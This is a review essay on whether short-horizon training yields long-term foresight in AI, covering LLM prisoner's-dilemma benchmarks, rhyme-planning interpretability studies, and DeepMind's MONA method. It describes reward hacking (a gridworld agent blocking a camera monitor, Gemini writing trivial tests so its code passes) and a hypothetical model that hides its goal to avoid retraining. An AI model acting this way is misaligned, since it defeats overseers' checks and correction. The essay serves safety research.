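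As a contrast with his own results, Teo cites a benchmark in which, he writes, frontier models defect in the last round. The benchmark comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, who tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts stated the total number of rounds and used neutral letters for the moves. In the ten-round cooperation games, only some of the models behaved as Teo describes:

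| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in round nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero in round ten. In the last round, the Claude models cooperated far more often than people, who typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

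Affonso says backward induction predicts zero cooperation, but that prediction assumes that both players use backward induction. The nine frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and the two Claude Opus models, played against programs with fixed strategies. With the benchmark's standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, cooperating nine times against tit-for-tat and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is therefore close to the best possible play against an opponent that returns cooperation. The models didn't know which program they faced, but they could see its past moves.

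Affonso suggests that Claude models cooperate in the last round because they value cooperation for its own sake, since they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even then. He acknowledges that they may instead not apply backward induction to such choices. Part of the decline in their cooperation from 99 to 57 per cent may also be unrelated to the approaching end. Some of the opposing programs always defect, and Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after an opponent cooperated but only 4.5 per cent after an opponent defected. Retaliation alone would therefore lower its average cooperation rate after the first round.

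GPT-5 Nano's play is the hardest to interpret. Affonso describes the model as treating each round as a separate decision, but full backward induction would lead to the same moves. The benchmark includes a more direct test of backward induction, centipede games with 6 and 10 decisions. However, it combines their results with those of other games in a general score for strategic depth, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 across the models.

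Each frontier model also completed only one trial per combination of game and opponent, so small differences between the models mean little. Gemini's drop to zero is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Varying the chance of another round

Instead of fixing the number of rounds, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each one. They ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with 24 players, made up of copies of two language models and ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well gained more copies in the next phase. The prompts stated the payoffs, the chance of ending and the match history. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini responded very differently:

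| Chance that the match ends after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The payoffs were again 3, 5, 1 and 0, for which grim trigger can sustain cooperation between patient players if the chance of another round is at least one half. That chance was 90, 75 and 25 per cent in the three tournaments, so in theory players could sustain cooperation in the first two but not in the third. Gemini's play fits this threshold. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the 25 per cent tournament, where players had the least to gain from cooperating, and died out there after two phases. Short-sightedness does not explain this, because a player that considered only the current round would have defected.

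Payne and Alloui-Cros also had two language models classify a tenth of the players' written explanations. In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending, Gemini referred to the time horizon in 146 of 148 explanations, and it cooperated in only about 1 per cent of those cases. GPT-4o mini referred to the horizon in 3 of 10 explanations and cooperated in all ten cases. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 per cent chance of ending and then recommended cooperating to build trust in case the match continued. A model can therefore state the right information about the horizon without giving it sensible weight.

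Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the chance of a game ending makes memorised answers less useful, and that the models must therefore have reasoned about their choices. But a model could produce Gemini's results by following the well-known rule of defecting when a game is about to end. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and both models are now old. Still, the contrast between the two models shows that models from the same period can differ more from each other than either differs between a 10 and a 25 per cent chance of ending.

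### Reasoning about one round at a time

A model can reason at length and still consider only the current round. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found clear examples in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its working before it answers. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, it supposed that the opponent would cooperate with probability p. Its calculation was:

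- cooperate: 3p
- defect: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1

The model defected because defecting scores higher at every p. The arithmetic is correct for a single round, but it holds p fixed even though the opponent's later cooperation depends on what the model does now. The calculation therefore leaves out the continuation value, as an objective with γ = 0 does.

Jung and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programmed opponents, two generous and two extortionate. A generous opponent helps sustain mutual cooperation, while an extortionate one exploits a partner who keeps cooperating. To measure how much each model responded to its partner's play, the researchers subtracted its cooperation rate with the extortionate opponents from its rate with the generous ones. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, had the largest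 difference, at 0.53. The other two reasoning models scored 0.33 and 0.02, while the two instruction-tuned models, which answer without reasoning at length first, averaged about zero.

The researchers then added a one-sentence reminder that maximising the payoff of a single round may not give the highest total over the game, without changing the payoffs or rules. Qwen3-8B's difference rose from 0.53 to 0.80. It cooperated more steadily with generous opponents, while its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed quickly. This suggests that the reminder did not simply make the model more cooperative, which should have raised cooperation with both. The same reminder did not make an instruction-tuned model better at telling the two kinds of opponent apart. In a separate test with five agents playing ten-round matches, the reminder also delayed the reasoning model's first defection.

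Qwen3-8B could therefore take later rounds into account more than it did by default. This fits the distinction between failing to foresee a consequence and giving it no weight. The reminder may also have clarified the goal, since a model that interprets its goal as maximising each round's score is right to defect. Either way, researchers who tested only one wording could have mistaken the model's default approach for a lack of ability.

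*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, the study that set traps in a network of facts, argues more broadly that step-by-step reasoning acts as a greedy policy, which means it takes whichever step scores best at the moment without working out where that step leads. If so, more reasoning can make each step's score more accurate without improving the plan. In the Grab/Share game, for instance, a model might check three times that Grab brings 3 points and Share brings 1, then choose Grab with more confidence. As a remedy, the paper proposes explicit look-ahead before each choice.

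The claim describes Qwen3-8B's calculation well, but it can't be true of all written reasoning, because a model can compare whole sequences of moves in its working. In Chupilkin's finite-periods treatment, some notes went step by step from period ten back to period one. Whether reasoning is greedy seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the task. Looking ahead is probably easiest in games with a known textbook analysis, because the model can imitate the argument, which it can't do with a network of unfamiliar facts.

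### Adding look-ahead from outside

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compared one-step reasoning with planning in the same model, Qwen 3.5-27B. Two copies of the model played each other in five repeated games: a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, and games about sales promotions, helping someone who may not work in return, and selling goods of uncertain quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. Kang ran every combination of game and procedure 20 times.

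The model chose its moves by one of three procedures:

1. In the direct procedure, it chose an action from the rules and the history, with its built-in reasoning switched off.
2. In the one-step procedure, it first predicted the opponent's next action and then chose a response to it.
3. In the planning procedure, it judged which strategy from a list the opponent was probably following. The procedure then simulated how play would continue under different strategies of its own and chose an action accordingly.

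Kang described a cooperative strategy to the agents and told them to expect the opponent to follow it. He measured how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched that strategy's cooperative path. He also used a looser measure that counted play matching any equilibrium of the single-round game, such as mutual defection.

| Measure | Direct | One-step | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
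| Cooperative path, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Cooperative path, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The three procedures scored almost equally well on the looser measure, but the one-step procedure failed completely on the stricter one. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and defecting against a cooperator gives 5, so if the other player is predicted to cooperate, the best response in that round is to defect. But the cooperative strategy then punishes the defector for three rounds, in which the defector can get at most 0. Over four rounds, defecting brings at most 5 points, while steady cooperation brings 12. The one-step procedure never compares these totals. Kang also proves that one-step prediction is enough to reach an equilibrium of the single-round game under certain assumptions, while planning over whole continuations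 can reach an equilibrium of the repeated game.

When the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy rewards as they played, planning still did far better than the other two procedures. But the agents that planned followed the cooperative path in only about three-quarters of the late rounds.

These results are good evidence that simulating the future can completely change how a model plays, with no further training. They are much weaker evidence about what the model would do on its own. The planning procedure supplied a list of strategies and a way to compare them, so part of the foresight came from outside the model, much as it does with an approval reward. Kang deliberately kept the model from using its usual reasoning in the direct procedure, and told it to focus on the next action in the one-step procedure. The comparison did not include the same model reasoning freely, which is how people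 would normally use it.

### Differences by size, reasoning mode and date

Larger models in these studies tend to respond more to the horizon, although the evidence comes mainly from one model family. In Teo's experiments, only the largest model distinguished between a known and an unknown end. Affonso found that larger models cooperated more within some families. Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and the larger Claude models about 70 per cent, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. But an overall cooperation rate doesn't measure foresight. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's harshest tournament, the more cooperative model was the one that ignored the horizon.

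Switching reasoning on made little difference to overall cooperation in Affonso's benchmark. Cooperation rates with and without extended reasoning were within a percentage point for Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed by two points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jung and colleagues found larger differences between reasoning and instruction-tuned models, but the models came from different families, so training data or model design could explain the differences. A better test would run the same model with reasoning on and off, and vary the length of the game in both conditions.

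Affonso found that cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Google's newer models also responded differently to the end of the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated in any round, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round and then stopped.

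The most recent models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released newer ones. The models that most clearly failed to respond to the horizon were much smaller or older, such as the Qwen 2.5 family and GPT-4o mini, so their results are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

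## Evidence of foresight that short-horizon training did not ask for

During pre-training, a language model predicts each token of an existing text. Its loss at each position depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. But training reduces the sum of these losses over the whole text, so it also rewards calculations that help only with later tokens.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show where this pressure comes from. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and imagine that each position i uses its own copy θᵢ of the model's parameters (in practice the copies are identical). The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the parameters, is then

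Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with the second sum running over every j from i to the end of the text.

The terms with j = i change the calculation at position i to improve the prediction made there, while the terms with j > i change it to improve later predictions. The j > i terms can lead to what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, in which the model computes something now that is only useful later. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, whatever helps the present prediction also happens to help later ones. To tell the two apart, they trained models without the j > i terms, which roughly corresponds to setting γ = 0.

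In one artificial task, the model receives a random number x at each position. The right answer is usually x itself, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network cannot easily calculate ten sines at once, so it does better to calculate one at each position and store it. At p = 0.01, a stored sine has about a 90 per cent chance of never being needed, but ordinary training still taught the model to store them. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the model trained without the j > i terms and 1.26 for always answering zero.

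On ordinary text, by contrast, small GPT-2-style models did little pre-caching, so breadcrumbs explained most of the useful information in their earlier calculations. Pre-caching became more important as models grew and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Choosing a future word and writing towards it goes well beyond storing a useful number. The best-known evidence that a language model does this comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's calculations using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit"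 and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test whether these features affected the rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them and activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time, and the last word was affected only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, so that it led up to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

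Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. And Claude 3.5 Haiku's training went beyond next-token prediction, so we can't tell from the experiment which stage produced the planning.

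### Tests on open models

Researchers can test versions of open models that have had no instruction tuning. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of them both with and without instruction tuning. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the model's internal activity across first lines ending in each rhyme, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the activity at a single token near the end of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line and some of the words leading up to it.

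Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to finish the remaining text. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had helped set up the rhyme. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal and occurs even in models with 1 billion parameters.

The steering result could also occur without planning. A model might write most of the second line without representing any rhyme, and use the activity at the end of the first line only when it chooses the rhyming word. Changing that activity would then change the rhyme.

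In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this by comparing the last word of the first line with the line break after it. In the largest models from three families, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. When they replaced this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, and still relied on the last word of the first line. A model can therefore carry information about a future word without using it, so a classifier's success is weak evidence of planning.

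Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, counting an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write both a later word and the words that prepare for it. One of their tests uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" will follow. Among the Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters did this reliably. Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the right article less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong one.

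Couplets gave weaker results. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time, but the steered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen found that the models usually began a line with little planning and looked back for the rhyme near the end of the line.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in still smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin replaced all of the model's activity there with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, the model produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, not a refutation, because the models were far smaller and the tools for finding features were different.

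There is good evidence that some models plan a few words ahead, but planning a whole line seems to be uncommon in open models of the sizes tested. The contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the larger Llama model shows that size alone does not determine whether a model does this. These results may understate planning in the much larger commercial models of 2026.

### Planning an answer and changing what comes next

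In pre-training, the model's predictions have no effect on the text. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the next input still contains the original "an". The model can benefit from preparing for later tokens, but it can't change the text to make them easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may weaken the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may strengthen that pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. They did not test this.

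When a model writes its own answer, each word affects what comes next. If training rewards the whole answer, it can reinforce an early word for its effect on the ending. But the early word and the ending are in the same episode, so this is foresight within the training horizon. Planning rhymes is also within the training horizon, since pre-training adds up the loss over the whole couplet.

A more worrying kind of foresight would lead a system to accept less reward now to reach better situations after its training horizon ends. Consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by learning more about its users, but it could also show them articles that make their interests more predictable or drive away the users who are hardest to predict. Training that counts only the present click is not supposed to reward changing the audience in either of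 these ways.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether short-horizon training removes a system's reason to influence later consequences. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, such as a change in a recommender's users. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the system does not act on it.

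Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is its own previous move. The agent receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting adds half a point now and takes away one point in the next round, whatever the agent did before. Constant cooperation therefore earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −½. At γ = 0, training should reinforce defection because it uses only the current round's reward. Agents that Krueger and colleagues trained in the ordinary way did learn to defect.

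The researchers then added an outer loop of selection, called population-based training. Many agents learned in parallel, and at regular intervals the algorithm replaced the 20 per cent with the lowest recent rewards with copies of agents from the top 20 per cent. When the population was large and the intervals were short, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the rewards were unchanged and γ was still 0.

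One reason is that selection can operate over a longer period than the training inside it. The inner training never connects an agent's defection with the lower reward in the next round, but the outer loop replaces agents whose earlier defections have left them with low rewards. In Carlsmith's terms, the incentivized episode was longer than the designers intended. The training horizon depends on the whole procedure, so an engineer who checks only the discount factor γ can misjudge it.

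Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every round, so a longer selection period can't explain it there. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation between an agent's present policy and its previous move. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to earn 0, while an established defector earns −½. A new defector earns ½ in its first round and may be copied, but from the second round onwards it earns −½ and may be replaced.

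A control experiment supports this explanation. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over each interval. The agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round.

Correlation can even produce cooperation without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 learned to cooperate most of the time. The agent kept an average reward for each move but could not see its previous move. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its defections followed other defections and earned −½, which made defecting look worse than it was. The agent began each run with an artificial memory of a bad defection and as though it had just cooperated. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

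None of this required planning. In the main experiment, an agent's whole policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and the agent had no way to represent the next round. The experiments are strong evidence that short-horizon objectives can produce behaviour that serves later rewards, but not evidence that the agents foresaw those rewards.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which agents rotate through separate copies of the environment. An agent that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever agent arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperators over defectors. In most settings, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with 10 agents and selection after every round it still reached as much as 20 per cent. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

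The remedy, context swapping, failed in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article raises users' interest in its topic, and users come back more often if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the extra change. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become less alike over time, so a recommender that rotates between them keeps getting users who need different recommendations.

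### An ambiguous experiment on steering

The prisoner's dilemma test is harder to use on an already trained language model. A researcher has to explain the goal in a prompt, and the model might cooperate because it imitates far-sighted people in its training text. In 2022, two LessWrong contributors tried another approach with OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which are fine-tuned versions of GPT-3. They expected fine-tuning on whole answers to teach a model to avoid words that lead to trouble later in the answer.

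The experimenters' prompts told the model to choose between two answers, A and B, with equal probability. They recorded only the probabilities of the letters, which are inoffensive in themselves. When one answer was harmless and the other contained insults or falsehoods, three of the four fine-tuned models clearly favoured the letter of the harmless answer across more than 1,000 prompts. When both answers were harmless or both were offensive, the fine-tuned models gave the two letters almost equal probability.

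The experimenters first thought that the models avoided a letter because choosing it would commit them to writing the offensive text. They later withdrew the claim that this showed foresight, because they noticed a simpler explanation. The offensive text was already in the prompt, so a model could have learned to avoid any letter next to such text without anticipating what it would write afterwards. Most of these models had also learned by imitating human-written answers and highly rated model answers, not by reinforcement learning on their own output.

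The experimenters planned to separate the two explanations by comparing prompts that require the model to repeat the chosen answer with prompts that require only the letter. If a model avoids the offensive option much more when it has to repeat it, that would suggest it anticipates the later words. Commenters pointed out a weakness in this comparison, which is that a model that predicts each next token accurately will already give a low probability to a letter that tends to lead to unlikely text. Accurate predictions one token at a time add up to accurate predictions of whole answers, so the model never has to sacrifice anything now for a gain later.

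A rare token that leads into very predictable text would make a better test. Suppose "this" is followed by a strange symbol one time in 10,000, and the symbol is always followed by a long string of the letter a. An accurate predictor would give the symbol a probability of 1 in 10,000. A model that gave it a much higher probability would be making a worse prediction now to reach text it can predict easily. The InstructGPT experiment could not detect this behavior.

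### How a stamp collector might come to plan for next year

Discussions of how short-horizon training could lead to long-term aims often use an imaginary stamp-collecting AI that is rewarded at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day. Stamps it collects tomorrow can't increase the reward for today's actions, so it is unclear why it would care about them today.

A model trained on short horizons might learn to plan further ahead by imitating the people whose writing it learned from. Language models can certainly write far-sighted plans, such as how an ambitious owner would build up a stamp business over ten years. If a model continues in that role while it controls real purchases, it will act on a ten-year plan even though its rewards cover one day. Some of the cooperation in the game experiments may also come from imitation. It is still conjecture that a model would keep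 such a long-term aim when nothing in the prompt suggests the role.

The idea that training favours goals without a time limit because they are simpler is also conjecture. It assumes that a goal that is short to state in English is also easy for a network to learn, but a network may not represent its goals in sentences. Training may also give it habits that fit the daily task without any general goal of collecting stamps. None of the experiments described here tests whether networks prefer the simpler goal.

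Selection across episodes has better support. Suppose engineers run 100 stamp collectors and update each one every 10 days by ordinary training. Every 50 days, they replace the 50 that have collected the fewest stamps with copies of the other 50. A collector that spends its first week making contacts with dealers may do badly at first and still survive day 50. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this effect, but only in very simple environments and with frequent, automatic selection.

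Developers also select between models less formally, for example by keeping the training settings that gave the best results over several months. This could have a similar effect, but it compares far fewer candidates and may be too weak to matter.

People also disagree about what selection would produce. It might only preserve habits that happened to bring in stamps over 50 days, much as it preserved a high probability of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. A collector with such habits would keep visiting the same dealers after they had closed. Others expect selection to favour collectors that model the future and plan, because these can adapt to a change before they lose any stamps to it. Selection for planning seems more likely in varied environments than in the simple games tested so far.

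### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Carlsmith defines a "beyond-episode goal" as a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode, and he describes two ways a model might acquire one. The goal might develop for reasons unrelated to deceiving the trainers, perhaps because goals don't come with time limits unless training adds them. Or training might favour the goal because it motivates the model to score well.

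To illustrate the second way, suppose the stamp collector has learned to want only blue stamps, although its reward counts stamps of every colour. If it cares only about today, it passes up red stamps, gets less reward, and training corrects it. If it cares about blue stamps indefinitely and understands how training works, it has a reason to collect every colour for now, so that training doesn't change its goal and it can pursue blue stamps later. Because collecting every colour earns more reward each day, training might strengthen its concern for the distant future, even though the reward for each stamp arrives on the day it is collected.

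Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt both accounts. A model with a beyond-episode goal will sometimes give up reward in the present episode for a later benefit, and training will then penalise it. Developers can deliberately tempt the model to do this, ideally before it understands that it is in training, because afterwards it might resist to hide its goal. This would make beyond-episode goals harder to sustain, though it would not remove one that never conflicts with the reward during training.

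The second account also requires ordinary training to produce a long-term goal. Training changes a model in small steps and generally keeps a change only if it improves the score. A slight concern for next year's blue stamps may not be enough to make the collector pick up red ones today, and then training would have no improvement to reinforce. Training could also correct the goal directly by making the collector want stamps of every colour today. This would earn as much reward without requiring the collector to care about the future or work out how training might change its goal. Defenders of the second account reply that extending an existing goal may be a smaller change than replacing it, but nobody knows how to compare the two changes in a real network.

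Both accounts remain conjectures about how training works. The rhyme experiments concern plans within one short text, and Krueger and colleagues' agents were too simple to have goals in Carlsmith's sense. For a direct test, researchers would train a capable model on short episodes, rule out imitation and selection across episodes, and then check whether the model gives up reward in one episode to gain more in the next. This test could still miss a model like the blue-stamp collector, which might avoid giving up reward during training because doing so would reveal the goal it is trying to protect.

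## Experiments on short horizons as a safeguard against reward hacking

Even if short-horizon training can't guarantee that a model has no long-term goals, it might keep training from rewarding harmful plans. Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) has this narrower aim. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. MONA does not address unwanted goals that a model acquires for other reasons.

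### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues call a hack single-step if one undesired action earns high reward by itself. For example, a chatbot may agree with users' mistaken beliefs because users rate agreement highly. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which would earn the reward without the others.

The Camera Dropbox gridworld contains a multi-step hack. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent can prevent this by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns no points, but the agent can't get the second point without doing so.

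Multi-step hacks can be much harder to catch. An early step can make the evaluation of later steps unreliable, as blocking the camera does, and a long series of steps can lead to situations that people don't understand. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Winning at Go is easy to define, so a strange move that helped AlphaGo win was a good one. When the reward only approximates what people want, a strange plan that earns high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and an overseer who doesn't understand the plan can't tell which. Developers usually change the reward after noticing a hack, which doesn't help with hacks that nobody notices.

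### How MONA assigns reward

MONA changes how training distributes credit after the agent has acted:

1. The agent plays through a whole episode as usual.
2. The algorithm cuts the episode into single steps and treats each one as an episode of its own.
3. Each action receives its immediate reward, rᴵ, plus an approval reward, rᴬ, based on the overseer's forecast.
4. The algorithm then runs an ordinary training update on these one-step episodes.

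The action gets no credit for later rewards. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule, or another AI model. It can take a long time over a judgement, or even commission a research project, because training can wait for the result. But it must not base its approval on what actually happened after the action.

An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. The overseer can avoid rewarding a hack without recognising it. For example, an overseer who doesn't know why an agent is pushing a box towards the camera can withhold approval because they see no reason to give it.

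### The incentive theorem

Farquhar and colleagues make this argument precise using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each event to the events it directly affects. An agent has a "control incentive" over an event if it could score higher by controlling that event directly. According to an earlier result, when a diagram has one decision, this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the event, to a reward that counts towards the agent's objective.

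Suppose the agent is choosing action aᵢ, which directly affects situation sᵢ. According to the theorem, a MONA agent has a control incentive over sᵢ and this step's two rewards, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not over any later situation or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every situation and reward from this step to the end of the episode.

The proof follows the arrows. For an ordinary agent, each later reward rⱼ lies at the end of a chain

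aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

and counts towards the objective, so the agent has an incentive to control everything along the chain. For a MONA agent, the action still affects later situations, but only two rewards count when the algorithm judges aᵢ. The chains leading to them are aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ. Neither passes through a later situation, so the agent gains nothing at this step by influencing one.

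Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is. The theorem also covers only what the training objective rewards, so a model might still carry out a multi-step hack because of habits or goals that come from elsewhere.

The diagram also has to include every way reward can affect training. If engineers trained many agents with MONA and kept those with the highest total reward, later rewards would influence which early actions the remaining agents took. This kind of selection led agents with γ = 0 to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues designed.

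### Writing the tests and then the code

In the main language-model experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on short Python problems. The task represents work that developers can't fully check themselves, so that they depend on the agent for part of the evaluation. It has two steps:

- In the first step, the model reads a problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another copy of Gemini rates whether each test is valid and correct. This rating serves as the approval.
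- In the second step, the model writes code to solve the problem. Its reward is the fraction of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for long code.

Both training methods used the same rewards. In ordinary training, but not in MONA, the reward for the code also counted towards the tests. The rating of the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose the rater gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.8, and the model's code passes 70 per cent of the thorough tests and all the trivial ones. If we ignore the length penalty, the tests receive this credit:

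| Tests written | Weighted rating | Reward for the code | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA favours the thorough tests, although only by 0.01.

The researchers trained the model ten times with each method. With ordinary training, the model got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on high-quality tests it had not seen. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its code did better on the unseen tests. Farquhar and colleagues plot these scores over training but do not state final values.

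Sample answers show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions of the model wrote fairly good code, but the one with ordinary training already wrote narrower tests. One problem was to write code that capitalises the first and last letter of each word. The version with ordinary training tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences.

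By about 500 steps, the model with ordinary training typically repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version called Python's sorting function. The length penalty of 0.002 per character probably strengthened the hack, since leaving out the sorting function shortens the code by eight characters and reduces the penalty by 0.016 points. Later in training, the model with ordinary training wrote code that always returned the same value.

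Both versions tried these hacks during training, so MONA worked even though its model had encountered them. Rating each step was not enough to prevent the hack, because the model with ordinary training received the same ratings and still learned it.

The experiment used an unusual prompt, which told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Gemini was already good at such problems, and the researchers wanted to leave room for improvement. They believe the prompt affected what the model tried and learned in subtle ways. It may have made poor tests more likely from the start, but it can't fully explain the hacking, because they report that ordinary training also led to hacking without it. Without the prompt, MONA avoided the hack but taught the model nothing new.

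### How much depended on the rater

In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who led the coding experiment, why MONA had worked. A trivial test can be perfectly correct, so if the rater judges only correctness, trivial and thorough tests score the same, and MONA gives the model no reason to prefer thorough ones. In the example above, both would receive 0.09 if the rater gave each 0.9.

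Lindner replied that the rater probably also gave more thorough tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. He thought this was probably the main reason the MONA model did not write trivial tests. The team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness, but Lindner expected the model would still write reasonable tests, because it tended to do so initially and nothing in training would discourage this. Filan was less sure, since trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

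The short horizon clearly mattered, because the same rater did not prevent the hack in ordinary training. MONA removed the pressure towards trivial tests, but the preference for good tests had to come from the rater or the model's initial habits. Lindner argued that such a preference is realistic, because the early steps of a hack usually look odd to people, who will therefore rate them at least slightly below honest work. This assumption could fail, for example, if an overseer preferred simple tests because they were easier to read, in which case MONA would train the model to write them.

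### Varying the horizon in the gridworld

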